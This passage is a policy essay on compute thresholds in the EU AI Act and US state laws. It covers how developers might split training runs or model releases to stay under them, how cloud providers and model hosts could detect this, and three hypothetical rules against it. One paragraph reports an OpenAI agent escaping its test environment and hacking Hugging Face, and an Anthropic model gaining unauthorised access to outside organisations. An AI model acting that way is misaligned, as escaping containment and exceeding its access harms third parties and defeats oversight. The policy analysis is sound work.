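The original version of New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. Adding up the spending made very little difference, because an ordinary frontier model had to cost more than $100 million by itself, so one was enough to meet the total. The sum mattered only for models distilled from a frontier model, which the bill covered if they cost more than $5 million each. A developer could have reached $100 million with 20 of those. Other models below 10^26 operations did not count, however many a developer trained.

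The distillation clause covered a new model because of the model it was distilled from, without adding up any compute, which is one way to avoid the gap in the EU's count. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. The amended law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. It largely follows California's definitions and replaces the spending total with a revenue test of $500 million.

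### Two earlier attempts

California had previously considered much broader rules for derivatives. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have been responsible for the result as a new covered model. Below those figures, the original developer would still have had duties concerning the modified version, as well as copies that someone combined with other software.

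This would have closed the gap in which nobody is responsible for a modified model. A serious objection was that it would also have made developers of open models responsible for changes they could neither see nor prevent. The bill's derivative rule would not have applied to three models that each started below the threshold, because a derivative had to come from a covered model. In his veto message, Newsom criticised the focus on large, expensive models and warned that smaller, specialised ones might be as dangerous or more so.

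President Biden's Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. It had no rule for adding separate models together. The order also required reports on very large computing clusters, but it defined a cluster as machines in a single data centre, so an owner could have avoided reporting by splitting the machines between two sites. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

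| Rule | Compute threshold | Developer's later training | Changes by someone else | Totals across a company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as the Commission reads it | 10^25 | Added to the same model | Modifier responsible after a significant change; the indicator is one-third of the original compute | None for separately trained models |
| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 | Added | Modifier responsible only if its own compute passes the threshold | Revenue, including affiliates |
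| RAISE Act as amended (New York) | 10^26 | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | Revenue of $500 million |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 and $100 million | Original developer still responsible | Modifier responsible from 3 × 10^25 and $10 million; original developer below that | None |
| Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological data | No specific rule | No specific rule | None for models |

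### Loopholes in counting compute

Pistillo and Villalobos published their paper on loopholes a few months before the EU guidelines. They examined four ways to increase capability without increasing the compute that is counted: fine-tuning a model, reusing an earlier one, expanding a small model into a larger one, and spending more compute on inference. Their proposed corrections include counting the compute used for earlier models as well as the latest run, and using other measures, such as capability tests, alongside compute.

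The guidelines adopt part of this. Suppose a developer trains a small model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, enlarges it and trains the larger version with another 5 × 10^24. Under paragraph 121, the larger model's total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the threshold, because it starts from existing weights. Before the guidelines, the developer might have argued that these were two models, both below the threshold. The rule largely closes the gap that Pistillo and Villalobos had found in the Act for expanded models. Fine-tuning by the original provider also counts, but reuse through distillation mostly does not, nor does inference.

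Even with better counting, training compute would remain what the guidelines call an "imperfect proxy" for what a model can do, and the proxy gets worse as methods improve. If, for example, better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of capability every year, a model that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10^24 in 2026. A developer could then release several models of that quality without any of them coming near the threshold.

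*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Its priorities for the year included a review of the threshold but not work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

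Raising the threshold would exempt many ordinary models from duties that are probably unnecessary. It would also make splitting more attractive, because each piece could be larger. At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a developer could release three models of 9 × 10^25 FLOP, each well above today's limit.

The best argument for keeping compute as a measure is that developers can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. The EU relies on this by requiring providers to estimate the total before the large pre-training run and notify the Commission if it will pass the threshold. Compute is also a single number that small companies can calculate without a team of evaluators. These are good reasons to use it as an initial filter, but weaker reasons to add it up across separate models, because the sum combines the errors in each figure with a guess about how well the models work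 together.

### What the EU has enforced so far

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. It can now request information, test models itself, require a provider to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the office prefers to start with technical discussions and to use its formal powers when discussions are not enough.

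The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office expected companies to have already checked whether their models met the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the office asked leading developers how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The office also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

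Some of the requests followed security incidents. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, says that the AI Office asked both companies for information after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that a spokesman said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

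None of these reports describes a dispute over how a developer counted training compute, merged its models or divided a project. The broad definition of a model and the one-third test therefore remain the Commission's reading of the Act, which no court has yet confirmed or rejected.

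## Can split training runs and split releases be detected?

The EU and California mostly rely on developers to add up their own training compute. A developer who splits a project to avoid the rules won't report the total, so someone else has to detect the split. For training, that would probably be the cloud company that rents out the chips. For releases, it could be a site that hosts models, or anyone who downloads the files.

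### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

Banks must check who their customers are and who owns them. Microsoft had already suggested a similar duty for cloud companies when Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, worked out how it might operate in the United States. A provider would identify any customer approaching a set amount of compute, along with the customer's ultimate owners, and report high-risk customers to the government. Providers bill by the chip-hour and can convert hours into operations, so they wouldn't have to look at anyone's code or data. An A100 running at its rated speed performs about 1.1 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a training run of 10^26 operations would be billed as roughly 90 million chip-hours.

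Between 1972 and 1985, regulators did not enforce the rule that banks report large cash transactions, and many banks ignored it. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, banks filed far more reports and customers tried harder to avoid being reported. Egan and Heim expected some AI developers to respond in the same way, by breaking large projects into smaller ones below the threshold.

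Egan and Heim also expected few customers to be near the threshold, since most use either far less compute or far more. This would keep the scheme cheap, but the expectation applies to customers who have no reason to stay below the threshold. A developer who divided a large project would look like several customers near the threshold, which might make the developer easier to spot, at least while such customers remain rare.

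*Governing Through the Cloud* proposed that providers should protect models from theft, keep records, verify what customers are doing and cut off those who break the rules. According to the paper, providers already record billing data, such as which hardware a customer rented and for how long, which customers can hardly falsify. Customers can more easily fake names, addresses and payment details, and providers can't normally see their code or training data. A provider would therefore have a much better idea of how much compute an account had used than of who was behind it.

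The comparison with banks is weaker for the largest developers, because several of them own their data centres or have close partnerships with companies that do. *Governing Through the Cloud* would apply the same duties to a company's use of its own chips. But a developer may have a lot to gain by not reporting its own use, whereas a bank has little reason to conceal a customer's deposit.

### Adding up a customer's jobs

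Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, proposed a method for finding a divided training run in compute providers' records. They assume that fewer than ten companies can host the largest training runs, and that these companies can record each job's size, speed and network traffic without reading customers' data. They also assume that providers verify customers' identities and report large jobs to each other or to a central body. Finally, they assume that developers will want to finish training within about 18 months. A large training run typically takes about 100 days.

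The assumption about reporting is the weakest. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that only part of such a reporting system exists and that the main obstacle is political, because several governments would have to cooperate.

The method first screens each job separately by its total number of operations, its operations per second, and the bandwidth between machines, which is how fast they can exchange data. Training a large model needs a lot of all three. A job counts as training if it reaches all three screening levels or the customer declares it to be training. A job that reaches only one or two counts as potentially training, and the method excludes the rest. For a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest screening at 10^24, because a higher level could miss the pieces of a divided run.

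The second step takes each customer's jobs that passed the screen and adds up those that ran one after another. It also adds up jobs that ran at the same time if they exchanged more than a set amount of data, and then tries combinations of both. If any total reaches the legal threshold, the method marks the customer for inspection.

Suppose a developer trains a model for a month, saves the weights and uses them to start another job the next month, and continues like this for six months. Each job takes 2 × 10^25 operations, which is only a fifth of the legal threshold but 20 times the screening level. The second step gives:

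6 × (2 × 10^25) = 1.2 × 10^26 > 10^26

So an inspector visits the developer. Running the six jobs at six cloud companies makes no difference, provided the companies share their records and recognise that the customer is the same.

The method also has a speed limit. Seferis and Fist would set it so low that a developer who stayed below it with one job at a time would need at least three years to reach the threshold:

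10^26 operations ÷ (9.5 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 10^18 operations a second

By then newer models would have overtaken the result. They argue that disguising a job wouldn't help much either, because a customer can add fake activity to a training job but can't remove the operations it needs.

Seferis and Fist argue that detection is feasible, but they didn't test their method on real or simulated cloud records, so nobody knows how many honest customers it would flag. The second step adds up successive jobs without checking whether one continued the work of another, so it would also flag a company that trained six unrelated models in a row. Such false alarms are tolerable if an inspector only has to ask whether each job started from the previous one's weights. Because the method counts unrelated jobs together, it could also detect a developer preparing a split release, although no current law adds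 separately trained models together.

Seferis and Fist identify one case in which the method fails. It doesn't add up simultaneous jobs that exchange no data, so it would miss a developer who trained the parts of a model almost independently and joined them at the end. Their example is Branch-Train-MiX, which joins specialist models under a router. They say nobody has shown that this technique works at the scale of the largest models, and the later experiments with FlexOlmo were also small. But this kind of training would suit a developer who planned to publish the parts separately.

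Other researchers have tested whether a provider or inspector can recognise training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power and temperature. Its software correctly distinguished training from other work 98.2% of the time, but accuracy on the hardest unfamiliar jobs was between 43% and 87%. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) instead measured the power drawn by a whole site. In simulations, this method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Only one of the eight disguises tested could evade it. In small-scale training, that disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. Even then, a day of monitoring caught at least 87% of the disguised runs.

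These methods can recognise training at one site. They can't tell that two jobs at different companies belong together.

### Jobs spread over several companies

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) doubt that providers could make this connection without sharing information. A provider might notice that a customer's machines exchange a lot of data with an outside address, but it wouldn't know what was at the other end. New training methods have also reduced this traffic, often by a factor of up to 500. Seferis and Fist think that for a very large model even a thousandth of the usual traffic would be easy to detect. Kryś and colleagues think that customers could probably disguise it and that work on know-your-customer schemes is moving too slowly to deal with the problem.

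Egan and Heim point out that US antitrust law may also restrict what competitors tell each other about their customers, although regulators have accepted the sharing of information about cyber threats. Two companies could use private set intersection to find the names that appear on both of their customer lists without revealing the rest.

This works only if the customer gives both companies the same name. A developer could rent chips through several shell companies. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal rule requiring companies to disclose their owners would help, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted American companies from it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends assuming that a cloud company's customers may all be working for one actor. That is sensible for checking a treaty between rival states, but as an everyday rule it would mean adding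 up the jobs of unrelated customers, and most large customers would come under suspicion.

Many developers also have ordinary reasons to divide a training run. OpenAI and Google have trained models across several data centres, and Kryś and colleagues expect electricity shortages to make this more common. In other projects, people contribute their own chips over the internet, and some organisers want to remove central control. A regulator would then have no single customer whose computing jobs it could add up.

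In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) concluded from a simulation that a determined, well-funded developer could train a model above the thresholds in current laws by using scattered sites, each too small for any existing or proposed monitoring rule to cover. Most of Rahman's recommended countermeasures concern people, money and equipment, not patterns of computing. Governments would keep a registry of AI chips, ideally with chips that can confirm their location. They would reward whistleblowers, inspect suspicious sites at short notice and investigate unexplained hardware purchases. They would also require owners to register groups of chips with a large total memory, even if the chips were fairly slow. Rahman rejects caps on internet speed because they would hurt everyone else, and monitoring of internet traffic because developers could evade it too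 easily.

Whistleblowing seems particularly promising, because a scattered operation needs more staff, any of whom could report it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their tips. An informant could also explain why a developer had divided a project, which a meter cannot record. A chip registry with location checks would take longer to become useful, because chips already in use generally lack the necessary features.

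*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a more sceptical view from Mueller, who argues that AI compute is simply distributed computing and that governing it would require total control of the world's computing infrastructure. This goes too far for now, because the largest training runs still need huge numbers of expensive, specialised chips, but the argument will become stronger if training across scattered sites keeps improving.

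### What a hosting site can see

Split releases are much easier to find than split training runs, because the developer publishes the pieces. Hugging Face, the model-hosting site, held 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026 (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026, *modelDNA*). The site can see which account uploaded a model and when, the model's files, and any description the uploader provides. Naming the model that an upload came from is optional, and nobody verifies what uploaders enter. More than 60% of the models on the site have no parent listed.

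The files don't reveal the training compute either. A common estimate for language models is six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

Anyone with the model file can count its 100 billion parameters, but can't tell from the file that it was trained on 15 trillion tokens. A hosting site therefore can't calculate that training three such models took a total of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP unless the developer discloses how much text it used.

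### Tracing a model's ancestors

Comparing two models' weight files can show whether the models are related, because models with a common ancestor tend to keep similar weights in the same positions. Models that started from different random weights don't have this similarity, even if they were trained on the same text.

In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues compared all 210 pairs of 21 models with the same design and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. Their test relies on the fact that shuffling a model's internal units doesn't change what the model does, but breaks its alignment with any related model. If two models match much better than they would after shuffling, the match is very unlikely to be due to chance. The test worked even for a model that had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens.

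For private models, investigators may have only the outputs. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, sent the same random prompts to different models and counted how often they produced the same next token. Two models were treated as related if they matched more often than unrelated models did. In tests on more than 600 models, the method found 80% to 90% of the true relationships, and 90% to 95% of the relationships it reported were real. Heavy retraining can hide a relationship from this test. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, tried the test on another set of models, where it found 146 of 160 true relationships and raised one false alarm among 2,400 unrelated pairs.

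Their own method determines which of two related models came first, which matters if the law holds a later developer responsible for a change. It uses a third model from the same family for comparison. The changes that turn a parent into each of two descendants usually point in unrelated directions. But the changes that would turn one descendant into the parent or into the other descendant overlap, because both undo the first descendant's own training. Across 176 models, the method identified the parent correctly 95.3% of the time.

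Investigators can sometimes identify all the models that were combined to make a merged model. The fingerprint in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) linked a merged model that solves maths problems in Japanese to each of its three source models.

Bin Adil and Aamir's tool can also estimate how much of each parent a merge contains. Suppose that at one position the coding model's weight differs from the base by 0.06, the chemistry model's by −0.02 and the merged model's by 0.02. At another position the differences are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.03. If a and b are the shares of the coding and chemistry models:

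0.06a − 0.02b = 0.02

0.01a + 0.05b = 0.03

Only a = b = 0.5 fits both equations. The tool does the same with about 500,000 positions. For one merge whose maker had published shares of 36%, 34% and 30%, it estimated 37.1%, 34.7% and 29.1%. It still didn't certify the model as a merge, because the merging method had added too much noise. The investigator also has to list the possible parent models, and an incomplete list gives misleading shares.

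A regulator could use this to apply the EU's rule that a merged model's total includes the compute behind all the weights that went into it, but it would need to be careful about false matches. In the main test, Bin Adil and Aamir traced 13 out of 13 models to the right parent and made no false match among 107 unrelated pairs. Even so, the true rate of false matches could be almost 3%, which could produce many false accusations on a site with millions of models. They chose cautious settings for this reason, and they describe a match as consistent with descent, not as proof of it.

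Some developers may also try to hide a model's origin by rearranging its weights in ways that don't affect what it does, which defeats simple comparisons. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents a test that is unaffected by such rearrangements. In experiments with small models, it separated related from unrelated models perfectly. Its reliability on large models is less certain because the main check on public ones involved only ten.

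### What ancestry can't show

None of the tests on weights can detect distillation, because the new model starts from random weights and only imitates the old one, its teacher. Zhu and colleagues class such a model as independent of its teacher, as do Thakur and Khoury. The EU guidelines also leave the teacher's training compute out of the new model's total.

Three models that one developer trained separately from scratch share no ancestor. The main public link between them is the developer's name, which the developer could hide by publishing through different accounts. Tracing models' ancestry is therefore most useful for specialist models built on a common base, which the EU may already treat as one model, and almost no help with the separate models that current rules don't count together.

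The weights also can't show who will combine the models. A stranger may combine them years later on a private computer and never upload the result. A coordinator leaves no merged file to examine. The files may show that a developer built several models to fit together, but, as with FlexOlmo, that is not evidence of evasion.

A developer might publish separate coding and chemistry models to stay below a threshold or because customers wanted them separately. The weights could be identical in both cases, so evidence of purpose has to come from elsewhere. In the cash cases, some of the best evidence came from tellers who had seen a customer take back part of a deposit. For AI models, the nearest equivalent would be an internal plan for one large model, or testimony from an employee who had heard why the company divided it. An investigator would usually need legal powers or a whistleblower to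 get either, and might not get it until long after the weights were public.

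## How could an intent test and an aggregate test for AI releases be written?

No legislature has adopted a rule against splitting AI releases, and nobody seems to have published a draft of one. The three rules below are therefore hypothetical. They apply ideas from the law on cash and the law on secrets to published models, to compare whom each rule would affect.

The nearest published proposal, by Pistillo and Villalobos, concerns training. They imagine a developer whose Model A is below the compute threshold. Training a stronger Model B from scratch would exceed the threshold, so the developer instead fine-tunes Model A with an amount of compute that is also below it. They recommend counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because they estimate that fine-tuning with 14.4% of that compute raises performance by a statistically significant amount (about 2%).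 If the threshold is 10^26 operations, the owner of a model trained with 9 × 10^25 could still add 1.3 × 10^25 uncounted operations and end up slightly over the threshold. A rule like this would also have to add up successive rounds of fine-tuning, or a developer could avoid it by doing several small rounds.

Pistillo and Villalobos would also allow for methods that save compute. They estimate that enlarging an existing model saves 20% to 76% of the compute. One way to apply the top figure to an enlarged model that took 3 × 10^25 operations would be:

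3 × 10^25 ÷ (1 − 0.76) = 1.25 × 10^26

One proposed correction allows for a saving of up to about tenfold when a model learns from an earlier model. This and the other corrections give a better figure for one finished model. Applying them to several models that a developer releases separately would extend the proposal, and someone would first have to decide which models to count together.

### Adding up related models

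The first draft is an aggregate test:

> A developer must add up the training compute of the open-weight models that it and its affiliates have published in the past three years, if the models started from the same trained weights or if the developer built them to work as parts of one model. Shared training counts once. If a new release would take the total above 10^25 FLOP, the developer must first report the set to the regulator and test the models together.

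A developer that builds matching specialists has the same duty whatever its reason, whether to protect data privacy or to stay under the threshold, and the report doesn't imply wrongdoing in either case. The evidence would come from the developer's training records and from the weights, which anyone can check for common ancestry. A router published with the models, or instructions for joining them, would show that the developer built them to fit together. Being useful alone wouldn't exempt a model, because a developer could easily arrange that, as taxpayers can with the steps of a transaction under the interdependence test.

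*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists other measures a threshold could use, including a model's benchmark performance and its number of commercial users. Compute suits this rule better because the developer knows the figure before publishing anything, whereas a model gains users only after its weights are released.

The three-year window is somewhat arbitrary, and a developer could wait it out. But if the compute used for notable models keeps growing fourfold a year, it will be 4^3 = 64 times higher by then, and the first part will probably be worth little.

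Affiliates here are companies under common control. An Atlantic Council proposal on export controls would go further and treat subsidiaries, resellers and investors as the unit of regulation. Including investors in this rule would be a mistake, because Microsoft has backed both OpenAI and Anthropic, which are competitors.

The draft's consequences are lighter than those for a single model above the EU threshold. A provider of such a model can argue that it is not among the most advanced, but the European Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider, and the strict duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. That is reasonable for one model, because its compute is at least roughly related to its capability, but it would be too harsh for a set of specialist models that might perform worse combined than apart. Under the draft, the strict duties would begin only if the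 joint test showed that the combination was about as capable as a typical single model at the threshold.

A legislature could avoid most of this arithmetic by regulating companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that statutes should cover large AI developers rather than particular models. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the related argument that a model threshold set at today's frontier will eventually cover small firms that may be unable to comply. A company with the same duties whatever it publishes gains nothing by dividing its models. However, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, warn that regulating organisations works poorly for open-weight models and decentralised development, where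 many people share responsibility. Regulating companies would work well for a large laboratory and its subsidiaries, but not for unrelated developers whose models happen to work in combination.

### Penalising a purpose

The second draft is an intent test:

> A developer must not divide a planned model into parts and publish them separately in order to keep each part below a threshold. If it does, the law treats the parts as one model. The regulator may also fine the developer, but only if the developer knew about this rule.

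This rule counts the compute of all the parts, whether or not they share training. It sets no limit on the time between releases, though the regulator would have to act within, say, five years of the last one. The evidence would be project plans, budgets, internal messages and staff testimony. Several models just below the threshold could justify asking questions but would not prove a breach.

The word "planned" protects developers who simply train less. Suppose a laboratory stops at 9 × 10^24 FLOP because the extra capability isn't worth the paperwork. It has divided nothing, because it never created the rest of the model, whereas a depositor who keeps some cash in a drawer to avoid a bank report still has that cash. The laboratory has responded to the threshold as legislators presumably hoped some developers would.

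An intent test is harder to apply when motives are mixed. A laboratory may publish separate coding and chemistry models because customers want them, but also welcome the fact that both fall below the threshold. The regulator should have to show that the laboratory would have published a single model if the threshold had not existed. This standard is more lenient than the one for structuring cash transactions, and some evaders would escape by writing down a business reason. Documents written before the decision should therefore count for much more than explanations given after the investigation began.

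An intent test could require that a developer knew the law before it can be fined. Congress removed that requirement for cash after *Ratzlaf*, and the seizures that followed mostly affected people whose money was lawful. The requirement would hinder enforcement less for AI releases than for cash. A company that spends millions of dollars on training usually has lawyers, and in the EU it must already estimate its compute in advance, so it could rarely claim ignorance convincingly. The requirement would mostly protect people in universities, start-ups and volunteer projects. For example, when volunteers develop a model together, the Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider, and the coordinator may not realise this.

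A developer who didn't know the rule would still have to treat the parts as one model and do the testing, so the public would lose little. The regulator could send a warning letter, after which the developer could no longer plead ignorance. A statute should count deliberately avoiding legal advice as knowledge, because otherwise some companies would have a reason not to ask.

### Asking what an outsider could build

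The third draft, an assembly rule, adapts the mosaic theory:

> Before publishing a model's weights, a developer must test whether a capable outsider could probably combine them with what is already public to build a system with a capability on the regulator's list of dangerous capabilities. The developer must compare the result with what the outsider could build without the new release.

Government lawyers who make mosaic claims seldom say who the adversary is or what they can do. Some AI developers already ask a better question in their own testing, which Goemans and colleagues describe as "what capabilities can an actor with given resources elicit over a given timespan?" The regulator could specify an actor, such as five engineers with three months and $1 million of computing. Testers with those resources would try to build the system with and without the new model.

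The rule is based on added capability, so it doesn't require adding up compute. Everything public on the day of release is relevant, however old it is. The developer's purpose is irrelevant. The normal result is an evaluation, though the regulator could delay publication in a few cases, under the limits discussed below.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) supports this approach, because it found that people could misuse models in combination even when each was judged safe on its own. Public methods matter as well as public models. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that raised a small open model, Qwen3-4B, to about the level of OpenAI's larger o3-mini by using more compute on each answer. A test that uses only last year's methods would underestimate what the outsider could do.

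### Six cases

The table applies the drafts to six cases, assuming a floor of 10^24 FLOP. Developers who have used less than that themselves are exempt from all three rules.

| Case | Aggregate rule | Intent rule | Assembly rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One laboratory publishes three matching experts: a shared base of 8 × 10^24 FLOP plus 1 × 10^24 each | Report and joint test, because the total is 1.1 × 10^25 | No breach without proof that it divided a planned model to avoid the threshold | Test each new expert with those already public |
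| A laboratory improves the same model every year: 6 × 10^24, then 3 × 10^24 more each year | Report in the third year, when the total reaches 1.2 × 10^25 | No breach, because it is developing one model | Test each version for what it adds |
| Two affiliates each publish half of a system that took 1.2 × 10^25 | Report and joint test | Breach if they divided it to avoid the threshold | Test the second half with the first |
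| Two unrelated laboratories publish models that happen to fit | No duty | No breach without a joint plan | The later laboratory tests its model with the earlier one |
| A hobbyist downloads and merges those models | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt; the later laboratory should have considered the merger |
| A laboratory trains three unrelated models of 9 × 10^24 each because small models are cheaper to run | No duty | No breach | Test each one; coordinators are the main concern |

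The aggregate rule works best in the first and third cases, where the models probably combine well and one organisation has all the records. It adds little in the second case, because the EU already counts later training towards the same model and the developer would have to notify the Commission anyway.

The last case has the same compute figures as the three models that introduced this problem. If the laboratory had planned one large model and split it to avoid the threshold, only the intent rule would treat the three as one, and only if someone found the plan. This gap in the aggregate rule is perhaps tolerable, because models that share no training usually merge badly. Adding up everything a developer publishes would close the gap, but much as a weekly cash total would cover every honest grocer, it would also cover a company with a speech model, a weather model and a chatbot.

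Only the assembly rule covers the unrelated laboratories, but it puts the burden on whoever publishes second, like the seventh neighbour in the land-clearance example. A public testing service funded by a charge on all large developers would be fairer.

None of the rules gives the hobbyist a duty. Instead, they close part of the EU's merging gap by making a laboratory consider foreseeable mergers before it publishes. Nobody would be responsible for an unforeseen merger, but making the hobbyist responsible would mean demanding a safety evaluation from someone who may have done the merger in an afternoon on a laptop.

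### Would a probability restrain the assembly rule?

Without a limit, the assembly rule could justify delaying almost any model, since almost any model might be the missing part of something. Perlin's proposed probability requirement for agencies has no cut-off, but a developer needs a clearer answer before publishing. Regulators would also approve very little if they let the size of a possible harm outweigh its low probability. Perlin quotes former Vice President Dick Cheney's view that even a 1% chance of al-Qaeda getting help with a nuclear weapon had to be treated "as a certainty".

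Suppose the regulator may delay a release only if it makes the outsider more likely than not to succeed and adds at least 10 percentage points to the chance of success. Success would mean building a specified capability, since the chance of a catastrophe is much harder to estimate and testers can't rehearse one.

Even the easier estimate takes many attempts. If ten independent teams try to build the system and all fail, the true chance of success could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level:

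1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

To rule out a chance above 5%, 59 teams would have to try and fail. No regulator would pay that many human teams to test every release. AI agents could make repeated attempts much more cheaply, but copies of one agent may all miss the same idea, so their attempts are hardly independent.

The cut-off can also be split. Suppose the outsider's chance starts at 10%, and five laboratories each publish a model that adds 9 points:

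10 + 5 × 9 = 55%

The outsider now has a 55% chance of success, though no single release has added 10 points. If the regulator measured the rise from the start of each year, the fifth release would count as part of a 45-point increase. But the fifth laboratory would then be held back because of what the other four had done, and blocking its model would reduce the chance only to 46%. No choice of baseline removes this conflict between judging one release fairly and controlling the total.

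Unlike estimates about secrets, some estimates about AI releases can be checked, because outsiders start combining a model with others within weeks of its release. If a developer gave outsiders a 5% chance of success in each of 40 cases, about two successes would be expected. If they succeeded in ten, the regulator would know not to trust that developer's next estimate. A probability requirement would therefore restrain this rule better than it would restrain agencies, though mostly after a few mistakes.

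### Protecting lawful small releases

The floor of 10^24 FLOP is the simplest protection. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, that much compute would have cost about $700,000, so the exemption would cover nearly all hobbyists and many academic groups. The floor counts only compute used by the developer and its affiliates. If it also counted the compute used to train someone else's base model, a student who published a few small modifications of a model trained with 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP could be responsible for a set above the threshold.

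A developer above the floor that tells the regulator in advance what it plans to publish, and why the models are separate, should be safe from fines under the intent rule unless the explanation is false. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a larger bargain. AI laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security, and in return they would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Such a schedule would be good evidence that a laboratory had an ordinary reason for releasing several models. But each evaluation would need to include the earlier models in the series, or a laboratory could use the schedule to get the parts of a divided release approved one at a time.

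The cash cases also suggest some procedural limits. Being near the threshold should never be enough for a penalty, and developers should have a hearing before one takes effect. Regulators should also face a deadline. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any licensing regime for weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a prompt decision and put the burden on the censor to justify a ban in court. Under the assembly rule, a release could go ahead after 30 days unless the regulator had asked a judge to stop it, whereas the magazine that wanted to publish Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb waited about six months.

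Developers also need to know which definitions apply. Three American states and the EU have statutes on the most capable general-purpose models, and a bipartisan draft in the House of Representatives would add a federal definition, according to the Center for Data Innovation. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that Congress can set a basic definition and let an agency issue and update a more detailed one. That would suit the phrase "built to work as parts of one model", because the methods for joining models change quickly. The statute itself should state the conduct that leads to a fine, so that developers can find it there.

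### What hosting sites should do

Sites such as Hugging Face are the nearest equivalent of the bank, but current EU guidance gives them a smaller role. When a developer uploads a model to an online repository, the Commission regards the developer, not the site, as the provider. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes broad restrictions on open models but says that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration was reportedly considering an order to make US companies liable for hosting Chinese models.

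General liability would be a poor choice, because a site's operator can't see the training compute or the developer's purpose. A company that is liable for facts it can't check will tend to remove too much. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes an example from June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models. Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for every customer. Banks have similarly reported customers on weak suspicion.

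A narrower duty would fit what sites can see. Sites could require anyone who uploads a model above a set number of parameters to name the developer, its affiliates, any parent models and the training compute. They could then compare the declared parents with the weights and ask the uploader about any mismatch. A mismatch shouldn't automatically trigger a report, because ancestry tests can be wrong. Sites would also remove a model if a court ordered it, although copies would remain elsewhere.

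Checking the people who download models is more contentious. Just Security published an argument that making open developers identify their users would destroy "the core of open access", but the Commission accepts reasonable user verification under an open-source licence if it doesn't unfairly discriminate. Sites should leave these checks out, because these three rules concern what developers publish, and checking downloaders would achieve little once one of them had shared a copy.

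Developers could avoid even the narrow duty by publishing on their own websites, so the duty would mainly produce a public record of honest developers' models. A laboratory that had to test a new model together with older ones could still use that record to find out which models were related.

### Openness and restriction

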